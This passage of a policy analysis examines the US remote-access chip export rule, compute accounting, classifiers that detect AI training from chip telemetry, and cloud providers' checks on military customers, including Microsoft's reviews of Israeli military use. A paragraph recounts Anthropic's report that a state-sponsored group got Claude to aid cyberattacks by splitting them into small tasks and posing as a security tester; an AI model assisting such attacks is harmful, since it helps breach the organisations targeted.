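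Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to covered customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue doing so. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it does not automatically refuse those involving a Chinese customer above the threshold.

The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media site. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exemption raises the problem of purpose again, because a chip that ranks videos can train a language model at other times. BIS would need evidence from the data centre to tell whether the chip was used exclusively for recommendations.

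The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported (National Law Review, 2026). A company in Shanghai could rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule.

### What fits under 12 million TPP

BIS did not translate its threshold into hardware, but the National Law Review article does:

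| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

For the H100, the limit falls between 757 chips (11,984,824 TPP) and 758 (12,000,656 TPP). Providers usually install these chips in servers of eight, so the 95th server crosses it. At the May 2026 price, renting 758 H100s would cost about $1.5 million a month.

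This is a low threshold for a company that trains large models. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that rented about 2,300 chips in Indonesia, would have reached three times the limit even if its chips had been no better than H100s. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's abandoned plan for worldwide chip licensing, would have allowed companies to export more than twice as much without a licence.

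The threshold is very high, however, for most of the military work that suits rented chips. One eight-chip H100 server has 126,656 TPP, about 1/95 of the limit. The target-recognition job described earlier needed one such server for a week, so a customer with 94 servers could run nearly 4,900 such jobs in a year without coming under the rule, if the data centre had no other covered customers.

The rule also measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how long the customer uses it. In a year, a customer with 757 H100s could do nearly a tenth of the computing in a training run at Heim and Egan's threshold of 10^26 operations. That would be enough to adapt a freely available model to military work many times over, though not to produce one of the most advanced models of 2026.

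### Whom the rule catches and whom it misses

The rule depends on where a company is headquartered and how many chips a customer is assigned, rather than on whether the purpose is military. An investigator could check both facts without opening the customer's files, because corporate records usually list a company's headquarters and the provider's own systems show how many chips each customer has. However, neither fact shows whether the computing is military.

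An Australian company needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Australia to a Shanghai company training a shopping assistant or to a Chinese drug company searching for antibiotics. The rule doesn't apply if the Australian company rents a single server to a Chinese naval contractor to improve a torpedo's guidance and has no other covered customers.

According to WilmerHale, the total is also summed across all of a data centre's covered customers. A Beijing film studio that rents one server for special effects may therefore fall under the rule because its provider also serves a large Chinese internet company. The provider might drop all its Chinese customers, including the studio, rather than apply for a licence.

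The location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to who is using a server, though it is a reasonable guide to which government has power over the company. Militaries outside the 22 countries and Macau can rent as much computing power as they like, and a covered military user can rent through a company in Singapore or Taiwan that has no parent elsewhere. To address this, the rule includes a check on ownership and control, which BIS added to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Under that check, a company like Agencia, the Taiwanese whisky seller whose chairman also chaired a Shenzhen company, should at least face questions.

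Even when a seller knows who owns a customer, it isn't clear how much that ownership matters under the rule. Most law firms describe the covered customers as companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country. Jones Day describes a wider group that includes companies "owned or controlled by" people or organisations there. A Singapore company whose main owner is a Chinese individual would be covered under the wider description but might not be under the narrower one. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask both who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

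BIS has other tools for smaller cases. The controls on military-intelligence users and weapons of mass destruction still apply if somebody has the necessary knowledge. BIS can also tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular items. National Law Review reports that, under the new rule, such a letter concerns the risk that chips will end up in the restricted kind of data centre. It would therefore help BIS more with a large customer hiding its size than with a small military job.

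### The case for the rule

Supporters can answer that the rule was not meant to separate military from civilian computing. BIS (2026) describes its aim as bringing protections for remote access into line with those for physical shipments. The United States already bars Chinese companies of every kind from buying the most advanced chips, on the theory that China's total computing power matters to its military strength. If that theory is right, restricting a Chinese drug company's rental of 1,000 H100s is as justified as restricting its purchase of them.

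Heim and Egan's point that renting for harmless jobs can free a country's own chips supports this, because a test of each job's purpose would miss that benefit. IAPS's figure for rented computing power, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is nearly 900 times the new threshold. A rule that caught only customers with thousands of chips would still cover much of that total.

The strength of the case therefore depends on the threat. A limit on quantity is well suited to stopping a state that wants to train its own leading models, for military use among other things, because training on that scale is hard to hide. It does very little against an army that wants a better targeting system next month. A lower threshold wouldn't solve this. One low enough to cover a single server would also cover almost every Chinese company that rents an AI chip abroad, and BIS would have to judge their purposes one application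 at a time.

The gap for American data centres is harder to defend on grounds of consistency, because the same customer can run the same job there. The gap may matter less in practice if Tan is right that fear of US intelligence already deters Chinese companies from renting there, and leaving those data centres open may even have intelligence value. But a rule on chip exports can't close the gap, which is one reason for Congress to legislate separately.

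### The dispute over legal authority

The 2018 Export Control Reform Act authorises BIS to regulate the export and re-export of items and their transfer within foreign countries, but it doesn't mention renting out computing time. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has authority to impose every part of the rule, and notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed a new law.

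BIS's best reply is that it is still regulating chips. Export law has long set conditions on what a buyer does with an item, and it counts a change of end use as a transfer. BIS already applied this reasoning to chips in data centres in its May 2025 statement. The 2018 act also lets BIS take other action needed to carry out the law, unless another law forbids it.

That reply works well for new shipments but less well for a data centre that bought its chips legally in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since. The end use has not changed, so it is hard to see what transfer has taken place. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. The penalty for operating without a licence may be more practical than legal. According to the rule text quoted by Morrison Foerster, such data centres will "face future export restrictions",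 so a provider that needs Nvidia's next chips has good reason to comply whatever a court might decide.

BIS now interprets the October 2023 control as covering any data centre in which a Chinese or other covered company is the exclusive or main remote user, with more than 50% of total computing power. On that view, some arrangements that companies thought were legal have been violations for three years, and BIS says those responsible "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable.

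The record gives companies a decent defence. BIS said in its 2009 opinion that computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and it didn't withdraw that opinion in 2023. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that the 2023 control was still in force for Chinese-owned companies abroad, but it discussed only who was receiving the chips, not who was renting them. It also told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice.

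### Nvidia's 51% demand

Nvidia seems to have taken the 50% test seriously. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November 2026, shortly before the rule came out, the company told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator that complied would normally rent less than half of its computing power to Chinese customers, although measuring business by revenue could give a slightly different share.

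Nvidia's test uses a percentage and BIS's uses a quantity, so they cover different operators. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies and pass Nvidia's test, yet it would be at about 65 times BIS's threshold. A small provider with 100 H100s, all rented to a Chinese game developer, would fail Nvidia's test but be far below BIS's threshold.

Nvidia can enforce its demand without legal authority because chips are scarce and it decides who gets them. It also loses money if it turns away good customers. Like the BIS rule, the demand covers nationality but not purpose. An operator could easily meet it while renting to the research institute of a Chinese missile company.

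### Costs for providers and other countries

Foreign providers now have to collect information that most of them never needed before. Crowell & Moring wrote of the House bill that cloud companies had built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power was not an export, and this point applies equally to the rule. A provider with Chinese customers can apply for a licence, reduce those customers' share of its machines, or lose their business. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve covered customers from the rest. This would make the threshold easier to check, but would be less efficient than running one large cloud. The threshold also applies to American companies' foreign data centres.

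The rule also adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. BIS considers these countries likely places for smugglers to divert chips. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An Indonesian telecoms company therefore needs a licence for servers that an American competitor can install without one, provided its supplier files the reports. A Brazilian university may also need a licence, even if it has no Chinese customers.

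Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. These threats may produce the cooperation BIS needs, since it largely cannot obtain records held in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur itself. They also give those countries a reason to buy chips from other suppliers. IST sees a conflict between national security and commercial competitiveness that the policy has not yet resolved.

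### Whether BIS can enforce it

The rule moves much of the checking to chip sellers, but BIS still has a lot to do. It has to decide licence applications one by one, including those from existing data centres that want an answer by 17 February 2027. It will also receive monthly reports on the five countries, notices about recommender systems and perhaps many self-disclosures about past rentals. Tan already doubted that BIS could enforce the controls on hardware. IST asks whether the intelligence agencies are now better placed than BIS to make enforcement credible, because the new controls depend on timely and detailed information about how companies use chips.

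Disagreement within the government could make this harder. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, summarising the South China Morning Post, quotes Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, who called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from the rule in this way. The same report describes a dispute over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. The Treasury Secretary said that his department, the Pentagon and the State Department had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a decision that lay with Commerce. Similar disputes may also delay decisions on dozens of doubtful licence applications.

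Enforcement will be easiest against the sellers, because they are few, many are American, and BIS can demand their files. But those files will contain a data centre's own description of its customers, and an operator that wants more chips has an incentive to report 900 Chinese-rented H100s as 700. BIS could expose that lie only with the data centre's usage records or some other measurement of what the machines were doing.

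## Usage records and workload signals

If an operator rents 900 H100s to Chinese customers but reports only 700, its usage records would show the difference, because it still has to bill for all 900. A power meter on the building would not reveal the false report, because the other 200 chips could be running for any customer. Combined with a few further measurements, the records also indicate what kind of job each customer is running.

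### What providers already record

Providers keep most of these records for their own reasons, since they have to charge customers and keep the machines working. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024, and set out what the records contain and how easily a customer could distort them:

| Record | Who collects it | How easily a customer can distort it |
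|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, network layout | Every provider, to set up the service | Very hard or impossible |
| Hours of use | Every provider, for billing | Very hard or impossible |
| Power draw | Some providers | Possible, at substantial cost |
| Traffic between and within servers | Some providers | Possible, at some cost in efficiency |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers | Possible, at some cost in efficiency |
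| Count of operations at each numerical precision | Few providers | Possible, at moderate cost |
| Code and training data | Providers don't normally look | Unclear |

Chip counts and hours are the most dependable because the provider creates those records itself. They survive even in a bare-metal rental.

The network layout can help show what a cluster is used for too, since large training runs need fast links between chips. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving the data centre. A training run exchanges little data with the internet while under way, whereas a public chatbot sends and receives data all day.

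Someone outside the data centre can observe much less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously, but a load of that size doesn't by itself identify an AI facility. The distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the internal network. A government that wants these signals therefore needs the provider's cooperation or its own equipment on the site. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing records as usable for oversight now, but notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers.

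### From chip-hours to operations

Estimating how many calculations a customer's chips have performed is called compute accounting. The estimate is the product of four numbers:

total operations = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves in practice. It is usually well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer with 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. An H100's peak rate is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

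60,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need roughly this much to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. On these figures it is more than enough, since about 38,000 chips would reach the threshold in 90 days and 60,000 would reach it in 57 days.

A provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills, and the peak rate from the manufacturer, but utilisation is uncertain. If the provider assumes 100%, it gets a ceiling of 4.6 × 10^26 in this example without measuring anything inside the servers. Readings of how busy the cores are would make the estimate more accurate. Power readings also help, although power isn't proportional to the work done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing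 is consistent with a given power trace.

The total covers everything the customer ran, whether that was one large training run, a dozen small ones or a chatbot. It is therefore an upper limit on the size of any single job.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies the same arithmetic to agreements between states. A data centre would keep a register of its chips' activities, inspectors would check the entries, and the operator would show that too few chip-hours were unaccounted for to allow a violation. This works well for a ban on very large training runs, but poorly for military use. The target-recognition job described earlier takes eight chips for a week, or 1,344 chip-hours. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 8.76 million chip-hours in a year, so its register would have to account for more than 99.98% of them to rule out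 one such job.

### Why training looks different from inference

Inference consists of forward passes, in which a model turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and then an update to the parameters.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the usual estimate of computation for transformers, the design behind most language models. For a model with N parameters, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token (a word or part of a word) and the backward pass about 4N. Training uses both passes and inference uses only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation for the same text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training takes about 42 billion operations per token and inference about 14 billion.

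*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on hiding training, because nobody can train the model without the backward pass. That is right, but the ratio alone isn't enough to identify training. A provider measures power and memory use, not tokens, and a server that answers three times as many questions does as much arithmetic as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on one type of H100 and measured how many calculations each performed per byte of data moved. In 101 of them, the figure fell within the range for training.

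Classifiers therefore rely heavily on how the signals change over time. Training repeats the same cycle for hours or weeks and keeps the chips at a fairly constant load, while the load from inference tends to follow demand. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the parameter update is the most recognisable part of the training cycle. Memory speed appears to limit this step more than calculation speed does, so power draw drops briefly each time.

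### How accurate the classifiers are

In the broadest of the 2026 tests, Rahman and Tajdari read nine signals from each chip once a second: how busy its processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and how much data moved in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Nvidia's standard monitoring software supplies all nine without slowing the job or exposing the customer's code or data.

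They collected these readings on nine chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, over 1,404 runs and about 117 chip-hours. The runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. They then used a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict from these statistics whether the chip was training a model. They always tested it on runs excluded from its own training data.

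The classifier classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. Its recall was 98.9%, so it missed about one training window in 90. Its false-positive rate was 3.06%, so it mistook about one in 33 of the other windows for training. When it reported training, it was right 97.4% of the time, but this figure depends on the mix of jobs. More than 60% of the test runs were training. In a data centre that mostly runs chatbots, false alarms would make up a larger share of the classifier's reports of training.

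The method also transferred well between chips. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy was above 99%, whichever model they left out. Deliberately disguising a workload lowers accuracy, to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases that were not in the training data.

The tests used at most eight chips in one machine, all made by Nvidia. Most of this research aims to detect far larger training runs, but the target-recognition job is that small. A more serious gap is that none of the tests involved a service answering many users at once, as a commercial chatbot does. The results also assume that nobody has falsified the readings. A provider monitoring a customer can often rely on its own measurements, but a government monitoring a provider would need tamper-resistant telemetry or an independent test. *Timing and Memory Telemetry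 on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such test, which uses timing and memory puzzles to check chips whose counters can't be trusted.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power use without relying on the chip's software, by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on. In April 2026, Ansari had written that no published study reported false-positive rates for detecting training from power use, so measurement has advanced quickly.

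It is less clear that these classifiers work outside the conditions in which researchers built them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings, also from an H200. The version built to resist disguise labelled all of a language model's ordinary prompt-reading as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4% of it but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. Heim and colleagues had already warned of this problem in 2024, when earlier classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy. They noted that researchers had mostly generated the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if every alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

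Kimpson instead checks whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. The verifier records the chip's electrical current during permitted work, then raises an alarm if the current later departs from those recordings. This method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained undeclared training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for most of those hours. Less than half an hour was declared inference, which was too little to rule out a rate of up to about six false alarms an hour during inference. The experiment used only one small model on one chip.

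The method depends on complete recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A treaty could oblige an operator to declare every job and let inspectors record each one, but a commercial provider with hundreds of customers could hardly do the same. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, because the detector reacted to non-AI work just as it did to hidden training.

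For whole buildings, the evidence so far comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a site's electricity use as one dominant job, either training or inference, on top of many smaller ones, and looks for the rhythm of training in the combined signal. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying chip activity from external measurements would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The 2026 results justify more optimism about single machines, but none comes from a large working data centre whose operator has a government's resources.

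### Jobs divided among providers

Seferis and Fist propose pooling providers' records to detect a large job that a customer has divided among several accounts or providers. Each provider would compare a job with three thresholds, for its total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job above all three would count as training, and a job above one or two as potential training. They suggest a threshold of about 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the figure in the 2023 executive order, because small jobs can add up to a large one.

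A regulator, or the providers together, would then add up each customer's suspicious jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged large amounts of data. If the combined total or rate was too high, an inspector would investigate.

The rate matters because a customer needs its model before it is out of date, which Seferis and Fist take to mean within about 18 months. Reaching 10^26 operations in that time takes about 5,300 H100s running continuously at 40% utilisation. Dividing the work does not reduce the combined rate the customer needs.

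Seferis and Fist reason through possible cases but do not test the method on providers' records. They find that it fails in one case, when the parts of a job can train almost independently and so exchange very little data. They consider this unlikely for the largest models, since even methods that cut communication 500-fold would leave a detectable amount. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also warns that newer methods could allow very large training runs on scattered hardware.

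The proposal's other assumptions fit military renting less well. Seferis and Fist expect that fewer than ten providers will be capable of the largest training runs, and that all of them will identify their customers and report to one another or to a central body. Far more providers, including resellers, can handle smaller jobs. Pooled records would catch a company that rented 700 H100s from each of two providers under its own name, a case the remote access rule does not catch. They would still miss the target-recognition job, which is about 500 times smaller than Seferis and Fist's first threshold and so does not need to be divided.

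### Why the signals don't reveal purpose

All of these methods distinguish training from inference, or AI from other computing, but none would distinguish military from civilian work even if it were more accurate.

Suppose two companies rent identical servers and fine-tune the same open image model. One uses 200,000 aerial photographs labelled for wheat and maize, and the other uses 200,000 photographs of the same size labelled for tanks and artillery. If they use the same settings, the chips perform the same sequence of multiplications on different numbers. Power, temperature, memory use and network traffic can then match as closely as in two runs of the same job.

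A simple rule of probability shows what follows. The odds that a job is military, after someone has observed its signals, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

probability of these signals if the job is military ÷ probability of these signals if it is civilian

If military and civilian jobs produce the same signals equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the signals don't change the odds of military use. A provider that thought there was a 2% chance of military use before looking at the power readings should still think so afterwards.

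The signals reveal little beyond the arithmetic the chip performs, as one of Kimpson's tests illustrates. In some runs, the chip went through all the steps of training but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. The detector flagged those runs just as it flagged real training. Current readings therefore don't establish that a job produced a trained model, let alone what the model is for.

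Rahman and Tajdari present it as an advantage that their method does not examine the content of computations, because this protects customers' privacy. That is an advantage when the rule concerns the amount or type of computing, and such a classifier could work well for verifying a treaty that banned large training runs but allowed inference. But the method leaves out the evidence that matters for a rule about military purpose.

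Some signals are detailed enough to distinguish families of models. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that identified types of inference job with 87% to 93% accuracy, although its measurements made the jobs at least 13 times slower. If an intelligence service already knew that a particular military program used an unusual model, a match would be real evidence. But an army that adapted a popular open model would look like thousands of other users.

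Counts of operations at different numerical precisions could similarly show that a customer who claimed to be running a chatbot was running a physics simulation, but not what the simulation was for.

### Clues in the pattern of use

A customer's pattern of use over months can suggest a purpose even when the signals from any one job can't. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often military customers produce the pattern than civilian customers do.

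A surge in use that coincides with a military operation is probably the best of these clues. The Israeli military's use of commercial cloud services reportedly rose in this way during the war in Gaza. But wars also create work for news organisations, aid agencies, insurers and companies that sell satellite images, so one surge after an invasion has begun is weak evidence. Surges that match several operations are harder to explain as coincidence. A surge that begins before an operation becomes public is stronger evidence still, because most civilian customers couldn't have known it was coming. Even then, the provider could usually recognise the pattern only after the computing had served its purpose.

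Unusual isolation is much weaker evidence. A customer may insist on bare-metal servers, refuse monitoring and allow almost no traffic to the internet. An army would want all of that, but so might a bank, a hospital or an AI company protecting its models. Little outside traffic is normal for training, but odder for a customer that claims to run a public chatbot, which has to exchange data with its users.

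A provider can more easily measure whether a customer is using too much computing power for its stated business. If a farming company says it is fine-tuning a crop-recognition model, the provider can estimate how much computing that should take. Eight chips for a week would be plausible. A thousand chips for a year would be about 6,500 times as much, and the company would have to be doing something else as well. The same reasoning applies to Agencia, the Taiwanese whisky seller. But the mismatch shows only that the stated purpose is incomplete. The customer might be reselling its capacity, speculating on rising prices or hiding a commercial project from competitors.

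Another limitation of this test is that usage consistent with a customer's stated purpose is only weak evidence that the customer is telling the truth, although usage far too large for that purpose does call for an explanation. A drone company that described its target-recognition job as crop recognition would use about as much computing as a company that was actually recognizing crops.

Such clues are most useful for deciding which customers to question. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers compare a customer's declared purpose with the signals and follow up when the two don't match. A mismatch would carry more weight if identity checks had already found a defence contractor among the customer's owners, because it would be a second, independent reason for concern. It still wouldn't show what the job was for, so the provider would have to get evidence, such as a sample of the training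 photographs, from the customer or someone else.

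## Content inspection and providers' terms of use

A sample of the training photographs would quickly show whether a customer was training a model to detect wheat or tanks. Depending on the service it sells, a provider may be able to get a sample without asking the customer, but the contract may not allow it to look. Providers' terms of use forbid certain purposes, but enforcing them can require knowing what is in content the provider has promised not to read.

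### What a provider can read

The provider can read very little on a raw machine it rents out. The customer's files are usually on encrypted disks, and a careful customer keeps the keys. Chips have to work on decrypted data, so a provider that runs virtual machines could in principle copy a machine's memory during a job. It could not read the data this way if the customer uses confidential computing, which encrypts the memory too. On bare metal, the provider has no software of its own on the server to make the copy.

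A managed platform gives the provider much more to inspect. If the drone company from the earlier example used a provider's training service, it would upload its photographs and choose a base model, and the provider's software would train the model. To do that, the software has to open the photographs. The company could change the label "tank" to "class 1", but the photographs would still show tanks.

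The seller of a hosted model can read every prompt and answer, but may not be the model's developer. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), found that the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. OpenAI said it had no partnership with that military. A customer who doesn't want any outsider to read its prompts and answers can download an open model and run it directly on rented machines.

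Managed services also produce invoices that name the service. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reports that translation made up about half of the Israeli Defense Ministry's average monthly use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the Gaza war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The ministry also bought speech-to-text conversion. Anyone with those invoices would know, without reading any of the content, that the ministry was transcribing a lot of speech and translating a lot of material.

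### How model developers look for misuse

Developers of hosted models mostly rely on classifiers, programs that score prompts and answers for signs of a forbidden use, such as writing malware. A high score can block the answer or send the account to an investigator, who reads part of its history and looks for related accounts.

The developers' published cases involve states more often than armed forces. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. It split the attack into small technical tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not attribute them to a military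 unit. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes bans on accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities, including some whose users wanted help with proposals for monitoring social media.

Both companies had the full text of what these users typed, which is far more than a provider of raw machines gets. The espionage group still made progress by lying about its purpose, because a request to test a server for weaknesses can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a legitimate security tester. The disclosures also cover only the accounts that the companies found. A malware classifier would not flag an army that used a chatbot to plan spare-parts deliveries.

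The definition of misuse can also change. In a February 2025 article, Mednick and colleagues report that OpenAI had replaced its ban on military use about a year earlier with terms allowing some national security work, and that Google had just dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance. A monitoring system built to enforce the old terms would have needed updating so that it no longer flagged some military customers as violators.

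### False alarms

Military customers are probably a small minority at any large commercial provider, which makes it hard to screen everyone. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, 100 of them military, and a test that catches 98.9% of the military customers and wrongly flags 3.06% of the rest. The test would flag about 99 military customers and about 3,057 others. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier achieved these rates in recognising AI training, and a test for military purpose would almost certainly do worse.

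- Military customers flagged: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99
- Other customers flagged: 99,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,057
- Share of flags that are right: 99 ÷ (99 + 3,057) ≈ 3%

The provider would have flagged nearly every military customer, along with more than 3,000 ordinary customers such as hospitals, game studios and banks. At two hours per flagged account, reviews would take over 6,300 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one reviewer. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one ordinary customer in 1,000, instead of one in 33.

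A flag from such a test might justify asking the customer a question, but not closing the account. A regulator that received all 3,156 names would learn little about any one customer.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's attempt to check how Israel's Ministry of Defense used its services is the best-documented case of a cloud provider checking a military customer. The ministry bought the services under its own name, so Microsoft knew who the customer was. Microsoft had no rule against selling to armies, but its terms restricted certain purposes, and the dispute was over what the ministry's units were doing.

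The first public evidence was about the volume of use. Mednick and colleagues found in internal company information that by March 2024 the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13,600 terabytes. Its use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

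+972 Magazine, also drawing on leaked documents, gives a lower figure for AI, with monthly consumption in March 2024 at 64 times the level of the month before the war. The two reports use different baselines, which may explain part of the gap. Both multiples also depend heavily on how little the army was using beforehand. Either increase would have been hard to miss in Microsoft's billing records.

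An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the army used Azure to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages, and that it could then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. Someone with access to everything on Azure might therefore have seen a translated conversation but not the decision that followed from it.

#### The first review

In May 2025, after protests by its employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that a review had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service. For the review, the company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, the statement appeared to be Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of its deep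 involvement in the war.

Microsoft said it could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply, or see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices. Both are outside Microsoft's data centres. The statement did not discuss how much of the ministry's data inside those data centres the reviewers could see. The finding of "no evidence" is weak if the reviewers could not examine the most informative evidence.

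#### The stored phone calls

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published the much more specific allegation that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

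According to this account, the project began after the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Azure let the unit store the calls of millions of people, and several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the collection to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

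According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units bought services from Microsoft. That much data could also be drone video or office backups, so the reporters needed human sources to explain the documents.

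Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. The company told the reporters that it had never known about the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was out of server space and that the files were audio. The source added that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

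#### The second review

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August 2025, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain services to a unit of the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, identified the unit as Unit 8200 and reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the unit had broken the terms of service by storing the surveillance data. In public, Smith said only that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting.

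The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. The evidence Smith cites is the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which is the kind of information billing systems record.

Those records already existed in May, so the second review probably succeeded because Microsoft had a more specific question to investigate. In the first review, it tried to determine whether its technology had harmed people in Gaza, which is nearly impossible to do from invoices. By August the company knew which unit, type of file and country to check. Microsoft described the new allegations as "additional and precise". Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

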